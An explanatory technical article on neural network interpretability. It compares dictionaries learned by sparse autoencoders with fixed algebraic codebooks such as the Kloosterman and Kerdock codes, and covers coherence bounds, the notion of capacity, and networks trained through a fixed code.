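# Can fixed algebraic codebooks replace learned dictionaries for reading neural network features?

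## Features, dictionaries and the two meanings of "replace"

A neural network, such as a language model, turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes with them. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent. Researchers usually treat the activations at one layer as a vector x in a space of d dimensions (d is 512 in the small language model Pythia-70M and 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B). They look for directions in that space that correspond to properties of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. A property that the network represents this way is called a feature, and a set of N such directions, each scaled to length one, is called a dictionary. Researchers usually get a dictionary by collecting many activations and training a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on them.

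Dictionaries can also come from coding theory, which studies error-correcting codes, and compressed sensing, which studies how to reconstruct a signal from few measurements. Both supply large sets of nearly perpendicular directions, generated by a formula or a random draw. A dictionary of this kind, fixed before anyone looks at the network's activations, is called a codebook, and its vectors are codewords. Codebooks are appealing partly because a formula needs no training and hardly any memory. By comparison, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 directions for Gemma-2-2B, which requires about 170 million learned numbers for the dictionary at a single layer. It is less clear whether a codebook can replace a learned dictionary, and the answer depends on what the dictionary is used for.

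### More features than dimensions

The natural place to look for a feature is the single neuron, one coordinate of the activation vector. That works less often than one would hope, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, developed the explanation that most researchers now work from: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. This is superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so once the features outnumber the dimensions, some of them must overlap. The activation is then a weighted sum,

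x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_N f_N,

where f_j is the direction of feature j and a_j is its strength on the current input. Most of the strengths are zero. Only k of the N features are active at once, with k far smaller than N.

The overlap has a price. The simplest way to read feature i is to project x onto f_i, and the projection comes out as

⟨f_i, x⟩ = a_i + Σ_{j≠i} a_j ⟨f_i, f_j⟩.

The term a_i is the strength of the feature being read, and the sum is interference from the other active features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an example small enough to check by hand, with three features in a plane, 120° apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −½. Suppose the readout also sets negative results to zero, as the ReLU function common in neural networks does.

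| Active features (strength 1 each) | Projections onto f₁, f₂, f₃ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| f₁ and f₂ | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| f₁, f₂ and f₃ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the reading is exact, so two dimensions can carry three features. When two are active, each is read at half strength. When all three are active, the vectors cancel and the activation is the same as when no feature is active, so no reading method could distinguish those two cases.

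Positive overlap is harder to remove. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, places five features in the plane as a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features, 72° apart, fire together, projecting onto one of them gives 1.31 instead of its true strength of 1, and ReLU does not remove the excess.

Sparsity makes the arrangement worthwhile. Shi and colleagues show this with two on-or-off features that point in opposite directions along a single dimension. Each is on independently with probability p. A ReLU reader makes errors only when both are on, which happens with probability p². It captures a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 99% at p = 0.01. The best purely linear reader captures at most half, however rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic features and saw similar arrangements appear (opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons)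 as they made the features sparser.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, because a neuron can come to respond to several things even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. It is also unclear whether every feature is a single direction. Shi and colleagues describe work that found days and months arranged in circles, which take two dimensions, though others dispute that interpretation. Learned dictionaries and codebooks both assume that features are directions, so any failure of that assumption counts against both.

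How bad interference can get depends on the most strongly overlapping pair. The coherence of a dictionary, μ, is the largest absolute inner product between two different vectors in it:

μ = max_{i≠j} |⟨f_i, f_j⟩|.

The triangle has μ = 0.5 and the pentagon μ = 0.81, from the pairs that lie 144° apart. If k features are active with strengths of at most 1, the projection onto an inactive feature is off by at most kμ. This worst-case bound is crude because it ignores both the sign of the overlap, which mattered a good deal in the triangle, and which features fire together. But coherence depends only on the vectors, so the designer of a codebook can guarantee it in advance.

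### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation and picks which dictionary entries are active and how strongly. The decoder, which is the dictionary itself, adds those entries up again. In the baseline form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, start from,

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b.

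Here D is a d × N matrix with the dictionary vectors as its columns, E is an N × d matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and z holds the N estimated strengths. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets how much error the researcher will accept for a sparser code. The columns of D have to keep length one, and Barez and colleagues explain why: otherwise training could shrink every strength and lengthen the columns to match, and the penalty would fall with no gain in sparsity.

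The penalty has a side effect, which is that it drags down the strengths that ought to be large as well. Gao and colleagues therefore switched to a TopK encoder,

z = TopK(E(x − b)),

which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone, and the researcher chooses k directly without having to hunt for the λ that produces it. With this recipe, plus some measures against entries that stop firing altogether, they trained a dictionary of 16 million directions on GPT-4's activations.

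Two numbers usually summarise the result. L0 is the average number of dictionary entries active per activation vector. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures,

1 − mean‖x − x̂‖² / mean‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a dictionary that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0.

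A good score on both does not show that the dictionary's directions are the ones the network uses. Gao and colleagues note that a dictionary of unlimited size could place a vector next to every possible activation and rebuild each one from a single entry, without any interesting structure. Finding the directions and strengths that the network uses is a separate aim, called feature recovery. It is easy to score on synthetic data because the experimenter chose the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues measure the cosine between each true direction and the nearest dictionary vector. On a real network nobody knows the true directions, so researchers rely on indirect tests.

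Four of these come up again and again, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, built versions of them into a common benchmark.

- Automated interpretability measures whether a language model, after describing a dictionary entry from passages that activate it, can use its description to predict which other passages will.
- Sparse probing measures how well a simple classifier detects a labelled concept, such as sentiment, from one dictionary entry or a handful.
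- Feature absorption measures how often a general entry, say one for words starting with S, stays silent because a more specific entry has taken over some of its cases.
- Causal editing measures whether changing a few entries alters one fact and leaves its neighbours alone, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French.

The absorption measure comes from *A is for Absorption* (2024), which found higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. Adding directions or activating fewer of them can therefore increase absorption. Of the four tests, only causal editing intervenes on the network. Shi and colleagues stress that an entry can have an accurate description, or predict a concept well, even if the network doesn't use it.

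### A dictionary one has and a dictionary one lacks

Recovering feature strengths from an activation resembles compressed sensing. The strengths form a long vector with few nonzero entries, the activation is a much shorter vector of measurements, and under suitable conditions on the dictionary the strengths can be recovered exactly. Levine draws this parallel but points out that compressed sensing takes the dictionary as given. The feature directions do not come with a trained network's weights, so a researcher has to infer both the dictionary and the strengths from the activations alone.

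Theorems on that harder problem, dictionary learning, show that the dictionary is uniquely determined, up to the order and scale of its vectors, when the strengths are exactly sparse and the combinations of active features are varied enough. Levine objects that features in real networks tend to occur together, which violates the second condition. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, instead use a theorem that networks trained for classification recover the underlying features up to a linear mixing, then apply compressed sensing to undo the mixing. But according to Shi and colleagues, the theorem assumes as many dimensions as features, whereas superposition involves more features than dimensions.

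A codebook would settle one of the two unknowns, the dictionary, but the code for each activation would still have to be found. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, notes that even with the decoder known, finding the best k entries for a given activation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. An SAE's encoder estimates the code in a single pass, and the accuracy lost compared with solving for each input separately is the amortisation gap. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point about single-pass estimation with a fixed, known dictionary. It adds that a unique code requires the dictionary to have low coherence or a similar property, and that whether SAEs learn such dictionaries is poorly understood. A codebook has an advantage here because its designer builds in low coherence.

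However, this advantage applies to the codebook's own vectors, which need not match the network's feature directions. For example, the three features at 120° could be read with a codebook that is the same triangle turned by 60°. Its coherence is 0.5, the same as the original's. With strengths of zero or more, as in a ReLU SAE, it reconstructs every activation in the plane perfectly from at most two codewords, so its explained variance is 1. But it doesn't recover the features. When feature 1 fires alone at strength 1, the codebook represents it as two codewords at strength 1 each, both 60° from the true direction.

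### Reading a network and writing in a code

"Replace" can therefore mean two things. A researcher can use a codebook instead of the SAE's dictionary to read a finished network. The network's feature directions were learned without reference to the codebook, so feature recovery fails unless the codebook matches them. Alternatively, an engineer can build the codebook into the network before training, so that activations have to pass through it and the network learns to represent features along the codewords. The codebook then doesn't have to match separately learned directions, and the premise of compressed sensing holds because the dictionary is known. The drawbacks are worse network performance and higher training costs.

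Levine's list of open problems treats the two separately. One problem is to determine when an SAE-style procedure finds the true directions of an existing representation, given their coherence and how often features co-occur. Another is to determine how much performance a small network must give up if the coherence of its feature directions has to stay below a chosen limit. Barez and colleagues call the second kind of work interpretability by design.

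In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) train the network through a fixed algebraic code. They hypothesise that any nearly orthogonal set of directions will produce interpretable features if activations must pass through it sparsely. Most SAE researchers, including Gao and colleagues, learn the dictionary from the activations because a finished network's directions are properties of that network. Mendoza-Smith fixes only part of the dictionary, choosing at random which few coordinates each vector may use and then learning the values at those coordinates. Like an ordinary SAE, this method is applied after the network is trained, so success for Mack and colleagues' method would not by itself support using a fixed codebook to read a finished network.

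## How algebraic codebooks are built and how many directions they hold

The same codebooks can be used to read a trained network and to train a new one. Most of the known ones come from error-correcting codes. The better ones hold around d² vectors in d dimensions (about a million at d = 1024), with no two overlapping by more than 0.07.

### From bit strings to directions

Take a string of d bits. Write +1 for every 0 and −1 for every 1, then divide by √d so that the vector has length one. When two such vectors are multiplied coordinate by coordinate, each place where the strings agree contributes +1/d and each place where they differ contributes −1/d. If the strings c and c′ differ in Δ places (their Hamming distance), the inner product is

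⟨f_c, f_c′⟩ = 1 − 2Δ/d.

Strings that differ in exactly half their places give perpendicular vectors. At d = 1024, two vectors have an inner product of 0 if their strings differ in 512 places, 0.0625 if they differ in 480, and −0.0625 if they differ in 544.

Error correction only requires codewords to be far apart, so that a few flipped bits don't turn one into another. Low coherence also requires that they not be too far apart, because a string and its complement differ in every bit and their vectors point in opposite directions. All the distances therefore have to lie in a narrow band around d/2.

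Checking this pair by pair is slow, since a million strings form about 500 billion pairs. Linear codes, in which the bitwise sum (XOR) of any two codewords is also a codeword, avoid the problem. The XOR of two codewords has a 1 exactly where they differ, so the distance between them is the number of ones in another codeword. A designer therefore only needs every nonzero codeword to have about as many ones as zeros. As Mack and colleagues point out, coding theorists have worked out how many ones the codewords of many classical linear codes contain, so a designer can choose a suitable code from the literature.

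Linearity also makes the vectors easy to compute. A linear code with 2^r codewords has a generator matrix M, a table of bits with d rows and r columns. Multiplying M by the binary digits of i, modulo 2, gives codeword number i. Each coordinate of the codeword is the parity (odd or even) of a few selected bits of i.

The simplest case is the Hadamard code. For d = 2^t, the rows of M are all the strings of t bits. Every nonzero codeword is exactly balanced, so the vectors are all perpendicular, but there are only d of them. In any larger code, some nonzero codewords must be unbalanced.

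### The Kloosterman code

Mack and colleagues build a code with d² codewords into their transformer. They credit the language model Claude Opus 4.6 with suggesting a coding-theoretic construction, but Lachaud and Wolfmann had already analysed this code in 1987.

It relies on arithmetic in a finite field with d = 2^t elements. Each element is a string of t bits, read as a polynomial in z whose coefficients are 0 or 1. Addition is XOR. To multiply two elements, one multiplies the polynomials and takes the remainder after dividing by a fixed polynomial of degree t that has no factors. Every nonzero element then has an inverse. The trace map turns a field element into a single bit:

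Tr(y) = y + y² + y⁴ + … + y^(2^(t−1)).

The trace is always 0 or 1 because it equals its own square, and 0 and 1 are the only elements of the field that do. In this field 1 + 1 = 0, so the cross terms vanish when the trace is squared. Squaring therefore turns each term into the next and the last term back into y, which leaves the sum unchanged. Because the cross terms vanish, the trace of a sum is also the sum of the traces.

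Now label the d coordinates by the field elements ξ and the codewords by pairs (a, b) of field elements. The bit of codeword (a, b) at coordinate ξ is

Tr(aξ + bξ⁻¹), with 0⁻¹ taken to be 0.

There are d choices for a and d for b, hence d² codewords. Adding two codewords adds their labels, so the code is linear.

For the coherence, take two different codewords (a, b) and (a′, b′), and let α = a + a′ and β = b + b′. Their inner product is

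(1/d) Σ_ξ (−1)^Tr(αξ + βξ⁻¹).

Suppose first that β = 0. Some element y has Tr(αy) = 1. Replacing every ξ by ξ + y reorders the terms, which leaves the sum unchanged, but it also flips every sign. The sum therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero and the two vectors are perpendicular. The case α = 0 works the same way after reordering the coordinates by ξ → ξ⁻¹.

When α and β are both nonzero, the coordinate ξ = 0 contributes 1 and the other d − 1 terms form what number theorists call a Kloosterman sum, K. Counting terms gives only |K| ≤ d − 1, which is useless here. A much deeper result, the Weil bound, gives |K| ≤ 2√d. Lachaud and Wolfmann proved it for these fields by matching each sum to the number of points on an elliptic curve, which is always within 2√d of d + 1. The coherence is therefore

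μ ≤ (1 + 2√d)/d = 2/√d + 1/d.

The field with eight elements is small enough to check by hand. Multiplication uses the rule z³ = z + 1, and the trace of an element is the constant term of its polynomial.

| ξ | 0 | 1 | z | z² | z+1 | z²+z | z²+z+1 | z²+1 | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ξ⁻¹ | 0 | 1 | z²+1 | z²+z+1 | z²+z | z+1 | z² | z | |
| Codeword (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
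| Codeword (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Codeword (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Codeword (z+1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Codewords (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ in six places because their XOR is codeword (1, 1), which has six ones, so their inner product is 1 − 12/8 = −½. Of the 63 nonzero codewords, 35 have four ones, 21 have two and 7 have six. Each of the 64 vectors is therefore perpendicular to 35 of the others and has inner product +½ with 21 and −½ with 7. The coherence is 0.5, below the bound of 0.83. The construction fails over a field of four elements, because ξ⁻¹ then equals ξ² and the 16 labels produce only four different codewords.

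At d = 1024 the code has 1,048,576 vectors and the bound is 65/1024, or 0.063. Lachaud and Wolfmann also showed that the sums take every value in the permitted range that is one less than a multiple of four. The largest such value is 63, so the exact coherence is 64/1024 = 0.0625.

At d = 1024, the generator matrix M takes 2.5 kilobytes to store, while a learned dictionary with the same number of directions takes about 2.1 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. For a fixed a, Tr(aξ) is the XOR of a fixed selection of the bits of ξ, so the row of M for coordinate ξ only has to contain the bits of ξ followed by the bits of ξ⁻¹. M therefore has 1,024 rows of 20 bits.

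Adding the d coordinate axes to the list doesn't raise its coherence, because each axis has an overlap of exactly 1/√d with every codeword. The width must be a power of two, so the construction fits Pythia-70M, with 512 dimensions, but not Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304. For Gemma, one can use codewords of length 2,048 and fill the remaining 256 coordinates with zeros, but then the codewords can't detect anything the network stores in those coordinates.

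More directions are available at higher coherence. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, use odd powers of ξ instead of the inverse, so that each bit is

Tr(a₀ξ + a₁ξ³ + … + a_{m−1}ξ^(2m−1)).

This gives d^m vectors with coherence at most (2m − 2)/√d, again by the Weil bound. With m = 2, the size and coherence match the Kloosterman code. At d = 1024, m = 3 gives about a billion vectors with coherence at most 0.125, and m = 4 gives about a trillion with coherence at most 0.19. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner needed such a set to prove how much a small autoencoder can gain from superposition. They think gradient descent is unlikely to find anything so structured.

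### Polynomials, quadratic forms and frames

Ronald DeVore published an even simpler construction in 2007. It uses the polynomials of degree at most r with coefficients modulo a prime p. *Deterministic Construction of RIP Matrices in Compressed Sensing from Constant Weight Codes* (2015) describes each polynomial f as a p × p grid, with a 1 in cell (a, b) when f(a) = b and a 0 everywhere else. Read as a vector, the grid has p² entries, p of them ones, so dividing by √p gives it length one. Two different polynomials agree in at most r places, because their difference has at most r roots. This gives p^(r+1) vectors in p² dimensions with coherence μ at most r/p. With p = 31 and r = 2, there are 29,791 vectors in 961 dimensions, and μ = 2/31 ≈ 0.065.

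The construction also works over fields whose size q is a power of a prime, and q = 32 fits 1,024 dimensions exactly. Degree 2 then gives 32,768 vectors with a coherence of 0.0625. Degree 3 gives 1,048,576 vectors, the same number as the Kloosterman code, but with a coherence of 0.094.

*Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (Deng and Raviv, 2025) constructs fixed vectors for systems that represent an object such as a green circle by combining a vector for green with one for circle. It starts from a Reed–Solomon codeword, the list of a polynomial's values at every field element, and replaces each value with a column of a Hadamard matrix. DeVore in effect replaces each value with a string containing a single 1. A rotation within each block of coordinates turns one codebook into the other, so their inner products are identical. In both, the inner product of two vectors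 is the share of field elements where their polynomials agree.

Under that formula, overlaps are never negative, which is a drawback. They average 1/q, so with q = 32 and 32 randomly chosen codewords active at strength 1, the projection onto an inactive codeword averages about 1, as large as a real signal. One would have to subtract the average codeword first. Overlaps in the Kloosterman code can be positive or negative and average only 1/d.

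Other constructions have lower coherence than DeVore's. *A General Approach for Construction of Deterministic Compressive Sensing Matrices* (2018) constructs p³ vectors in p² dimensions with coherence 1/p, half that of DeVore's matrix of the same size. In the numerical comparisons in *Compressed sensing matrices from orthogonal spaces over finite fields of odd characteristic* (2026), DeVore's matrices need far fewer dimensions than the newer ones for a similar number of vectors, but some of the newer ones have much lower coherence.

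Kerdock codes achieve 1/√d with far more vectors. Label the coordinates by strings x of t bits and give coordinate x the sign (−1)^Q(x), where Q adds up some products x_i x_j and some single bits x_i. If one fixes the products and varies the single bits, the result is d perpendicular vectors, a full orthonormal basis. A different choice of products gives another basis. To compare vectors from two bases, let Q be the sum of their two formulas, and let B be the t × t bit matrix with a 1 wherever Q contains the product x_i x_j. Squaring the sum of signs gives

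(Σ_x (−1)^Q(x))² = Σ_y (−1)^Q(y) Σ_x (−1)^(x·By).

The inner sum on the right vanishes unless By = 0. If B is invertible, only the y = 0 term is nonzero, so the total is d. The inner product is then ±√d/d = ±1/√d. Bases related in this way are called mutually unbiased.

At most 2^(t−1) = d/2 such bases can be used together. Each has its own matrix B, whose zero diagonal leaves t − 1 free bits in the first row, and two matrices with the same first row have a difference that isn't invertible. Kerdock's 1972 codes reach this maximum for every even t. Adding the coordinate axes gives d/2 + 1 bases. In four dimensions, these are the axes, the Hadamard basis, and the Hadamard basis with its last coordinate flipped, making 12 vectors whose inner products are 0 or ±½. In 1,024 dimensions, there are 513 bases and 525,312 vectors, with μ = 1/32 ≈ 0.031.

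The Kerdock code has half the Kloosterman code's coherence and half as many vectors, so it is better for some uses. But it requires an even t, which rules out d = 2048, the width of the larger model that Mack and colleagues trained. It is also nonlinear for d ≥ 16, so a single generator matrix can't produce the whole code.

Chirps are a similar construction that uses complex numbers. For an odd prime p and ω = e^(2πi/p), the vectors have entries ω^(ax² + bx)/√p. The same squaring trick shows that any two of the p² vectors have an inner product of size 0 or 1/√p. Gabor frames, which consist of shifted and frequency-modulated copies of one starting vector, match chirps in both number of vectors and inner product sizes when p is at least 5 and the starting vector has entries ω^(x³)/√p. Researchers have used both chirps and quadratic sign patterns in compressed sensing, and *Construction of a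 Large Class of Deterministic Sensing Matrices* (2009) cites earlier schemes of each kind.

Network activations are real-valued, but splitting each complex coordinate into its real and imaginary parts doubles the number of dimensions. For p = 509, this gives 518,162 real vectors in 1,018 dimensions with coherence at most 0.044, counting each complex vector and i times that vector separately. Kerdock's real vectors have lower coherence at nearly the same size.

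Smaller sets of vectors can have even less overlap. In an equiangular tight frame, every pair of vectors overlaps by the same amount in absolute value, the smallest possible for that number of vectors and dimensions. *The Road to Deterministic Matrices with the Restricted Isometry Property* (Bandeira, Fickus and colleagues, 2012) describes a construction that starts from a set of points and the pairs among them. Four points form six pairs, and each pair becomes a dimension. Each point lies in three pairs and gets four vectors, which are nonzero only in those three dimensions and take their signs from three rows of a 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix. Two vectors from different points share one dimension, so they overlap by ±⅓. Two vectors from the same point share all three dimensions, but two of the three terms in their inner product cancel, leaving an overlap of −⅓. The result is 16 vectors in six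 dimensions.

Near d = 1024, the version with 44 points has 1,936 vectors in 946 dimensions, with coherence 1/43, or 0.023. It has only about twice as many vectors as dimensions, while the SAE dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained for Gemma-2-2B had 32 times as many vectors as dimensions. More elaborate block designs give more vectors per dimension, but only at scattered sizes and often with complex-valued entries.

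### How low coherence can go

When N exceeds d, the standard lower limit on coherence is the Welch bound,

μ ≥ √((N − d)/(d(N − 1))).

Shi and colleagues outline the proof. The N × N matrix of inner products has trace N because every vector has length one, and at most d of its eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is smallest when all d are equal, so the squared inner products add up to at least N²/d. Removing the N ones on the diagonal and averaging over the remaining pairs gives the bound. The bound is reached only when every pair overlaps equally, as in an equiangular frame.

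As N grows the Welch bound levels off at 1/√d, so for very large sets it is too weak. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, who train an SAE with a penalty on overlapping dictionary vectors, give a family of stronger versions that average higher powers of the inner products. After removing the diagonal as before, they become

μ^(2s) ≥ (N/C(d+s−1, s) − 1)/(N − 1), for s = 1, 2, 3, …,

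where C(d+s−1, s) is a binomial coefficient. The case s = 1 is the Welch bound. At exactly N = d² the cases s = 1 and s = 2 agree, and beyond that s = 2 is the stronger of the two. The last column of the table uses the best s for each row.

| Construction | Dimensions | Vectors | Coherence | Lower bound at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equiangular frame from 44 points | 946 | 1,936 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
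| DeVore, p = 31, degree at most 2 | 961 | 29,791 | 0.065 | 0.032 |
| Random draw | 1,024 | 32,768 | about 0.19 | 0.031 |
| Kerdock | 1,024 | 525,312 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Chirps, p = 1021 (complex) | 1,021 | 1,042,441 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| DeVore, q = 32, degree at most 3 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Kloosterman | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| Odd powers, m = 3 | 1,024 | 1.07 billion | at most 0.125 | 0.041 |

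Kerdock codes and chirps are essentially optimal. The Kloosterman code is within a factor of two of the best conceivable coherence for its size.

In the random row, the inner product of two unit vectors is roughly normal, with standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.031 here. A set of 32,768 vectors has about 537 million pairs, and the largest inner product among them is about six standard deviations from zero, near 0.19. For a million random vectors it would be about 0.22. In general, random coherence is of order √(log d / d) when N is a fixed power of d, and an algebraic code removes the log d factor.

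Any two rows of the full table of Kloosterman vectors are perpendicular, which makes the sum of squared overlaps as small as possible. Even so, the root-mean-square overlap is 1/√(d + 1), or 0.031, practically the same as for random vectors, so a user who cares about average interference gains little from the algebraic construction. Its advantage is that it provably eliminates the rare pairs with large overlaps, whereas certifying a random draw would require checking every pair.

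A d-dimensional space has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions if the permitted coherence ε stays constant as d grows. For random sign vectors, the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). Summing this bound over all pairs shows that there is a set of nearly e^(dε²/4) vectors with coherence at most ε. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a theorem of Noga Alon which implies that no other method can do much better at constant coherence.

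But the exponential guarantee is weak when ε is small. At d = 1024 and ε = 0.1, the formula guarantees only about 13 vectors, fewer than the 1,024 coordinate axes. It gives around 28,000 at ε = 0.2 and 10 billion at ε = 0.3, whereas the odd-power code has 2^50 vectors, about a quadrillion, at 0.25. The random guarantee matches that family only at around ε = 0.5, where two active features can disturb a third by as much as its full strength. At the low coherence a codebook designer would want at this width, the relevant growth is polynomial, with d² vectors at about 2/√d, d³ at 4/√d, and so on.

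### Several quantities called capacity

None of these counts measures how many features a network can use. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that the superposition literature calls capacity, and claims that seem to conflict are often about different quantities. The main ones grow with the width d as follows, where c is a constant that differs from row to row.

| What is counted | Growth with d | What has to be specified |
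|---|---|---|
| Directions with coherence of order 1/√d | d^m for any fixed m | The multiple of 1/√d |
| Directions with coherence at most ε | e^(cε²d) | ε |
| Features that one linear map can read | e^(cd/k²) | Active features k, permitted error |
| Features that a sparse solver can recover | about e^(cd/k) | k, a suitable dictionary |
| Distinguishable activation vectors | 2^(bd) | Bits of precision b per coordinate |
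| Features that a layer can compute | d²/log d | Family of tasks, bits per weight |

The third and fourth rows concern recovery, which depends on how many features are active and on the method used to read them. The fifth row has little to do with directions. An activation vector with 1,024 coordinates of eight bits each can take 2^8192 different values, while specifying which 32 of a million features are active takes only about 522 bits, so precision does not by itself limit superposition.

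We can also divide the dimensions among the features. For unit vectors, feature i's share is 1/Σ_j ⟨f_i, f_j⟩², where the sum includes j = i. The share is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all the others, ⅔ in the triangle from the previous section and ⅖ in the pentagon. The shares add up to at most d. In the Kloosterman code at d = 1024, each vector gets exactly 1/1024 of a dimension. These shares describe the geometry and don't show whether anything can read the features.

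The last row of the table covers computing features, while the others cover only storing them. Each layer of a network computes new features from those in the layer before. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for the tasks they study, a layer with d neurons can compute at most O(d²/log d) features, even though it could represent exponentially many.

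The core of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose the layer only has to permute N on-or-off features. There are N! permutations, and a network that can be set up to perform any of them needs a different setting of its weights for each, which takes about N log N bits. A layer with d neurons has d² weights, so if each weight has a fixed number of bits, d² must be at least of order N log N. For example, specifying a permutation of a million features takes about 18.5 million bits, or 17.6 bits for every weight in a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix. Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that make mistakes on some inputs, and to tasks in which each new feature is the AND of two old ones.

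They also use a random codebook to construct networks of width O(√N log N), which is close to the limit. Each feature's code is a sparse string of zeros and ones, and the active features' codes are added together. To read a feature, the network averages the coordinates where that feature's code has a 1. An active feature reads as at least 1 and an inactive one as close to 0, so a threshold at ½ separates them. Applying a permutation and then encoding the features again adds noise of order N log²N/d² to each coordinate, so the width must be large enough for the next threshold to remove that noise.

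Errors would otherwise pile up from layer to layer. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts this design with that of Hänni and colleagues, which keeps features approximately linear, corrects errors between steps and handles about d^(3/2) features instead of nearly d². A version of Adler and Shavit's scheme also seems to arise in ordinary training. Adler and Shavit report that their later work with Dan Alistarh found small trained networks that route the inputs of each AND through a dedicated code of the same type.

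The limit applies only to a network that must be capable of every task in a family, so a single task could need far less width. The sharpest version also assumes that the outputs come in a fixed order. The matching construction assumes on-or-off features with only a few active at once, and its width grows exponentially with the number active. Real networks have graded features, and typically dozens of SAE entries are active per activation vector, so it isn't clear how close they could come to d²/log d.

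Mack and colleagues cite this result when they motivate their design, and the Kloosterman code's d² vectors do match it up to a logarithmic factor. But the two squares are unrelated. The code has d² vectors because it labels each codeword with two field elements, while the d² in the result comes from the number of weights in a square matrix. Adding a third coefficient to the code would give d³ directions at twice the coherence, but by Adler and Shavit's argument a layer of the same width still couldn't compute arbitrary functions of that many features.

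## The case for training a network through a fixed code

Mack and colleagues chose the Kloosterman code because they found it easy to implement. If their hypothesis is right, any nearly orthogonal set of directions would work, so ease of implementation is a good enough reason to choose one. Their test case is the ParityTransformer, a language model about the size of GPT-2 with a fixed codebook in every layer.

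### Why the choice of directions might not matter

Any set of d perpendicular codewords of unit length in d dimensions is a rotation or reflection of any other, and a network can absorb that change into the weights that write to and read from the codebook. Swapping one set for another should therefore change little except the details of training. With more codewords than dimensions, two codebooks are interchangeable in this way only if they have the same table of inner products. But if the inner products between different codewords are all close to zero in both codebooks, the difference may be too small to matter, because training can determine which feature goes on which codeword.

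The danger is that many small overlaps add up. When 48 codewords of equal strength are active in 1,024 dimensions, they typically disturb the projection onto another codeword by √(48/1024), or about 0.22, times that strength. Random directions give almost the same figure, which fits the view that the choice of directions hardly matters.

Low overlap doesn't give a direction a meaning, though. The meaning has to come from the sparse selection, which switches each codeword on or off separately, so training favors giving each one a distinct role. Ordinary neurons are similar, because the network's nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in the MLP layers of language models (the parts that process each token by itself) are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. Those neurons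 are a fixed set of axes that acquired meanings in ordinary training. They aren't an overcomplete code, so the finding makes the hypothesis more plausible but doesn't test it.

Image classifiers are an older example of networks that adapt to directions fixed in advance. A classifier usually ends in a layer with one learned vector per class, and it picks the class whose vector gives the largest projection. *Fix your classifier* (2018) proposes replacing the learned vectors with the perpendicular rows of a Hadamard matrix, which take little memory and need only additions and sign changes. According to *Do We Need Fully Connected Output Layers in Convolutional Networks?* (2020), earlier work had shown that any fixed orthogonal matrix could replace the learned one without hurting performance. But a space has only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions, so a Hadamard classifier would limit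 the image network ResNet-18, which has 512 dimensions before its last layer, to 512 classes.

*Regular Polytope Networks* (2021) gets around this by placing the classes at the corners of regular polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of the triangle and the cube. In d dimensions, where d is at least five, there are only three kinds: the simplex, with d + 1 corners, all equally far apart; the cross-polytope, with 2d; and the cube, with 2^d. The cube can hold the most classes, but the unit vectors to neighbouring corners have an inner product of 1 − 2/d, so they are almost parallel when d is large. During training, the network's features gathered more closely around the fixed vectors.

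These classifiers show that training can steer a network's representations toward directions chosen in advance, but their labels determined what each direction meant. Nobody assigns meanings to the codewords in a ParityTransformer, so experiments would have to show whether they acquire meanings that people can describe.

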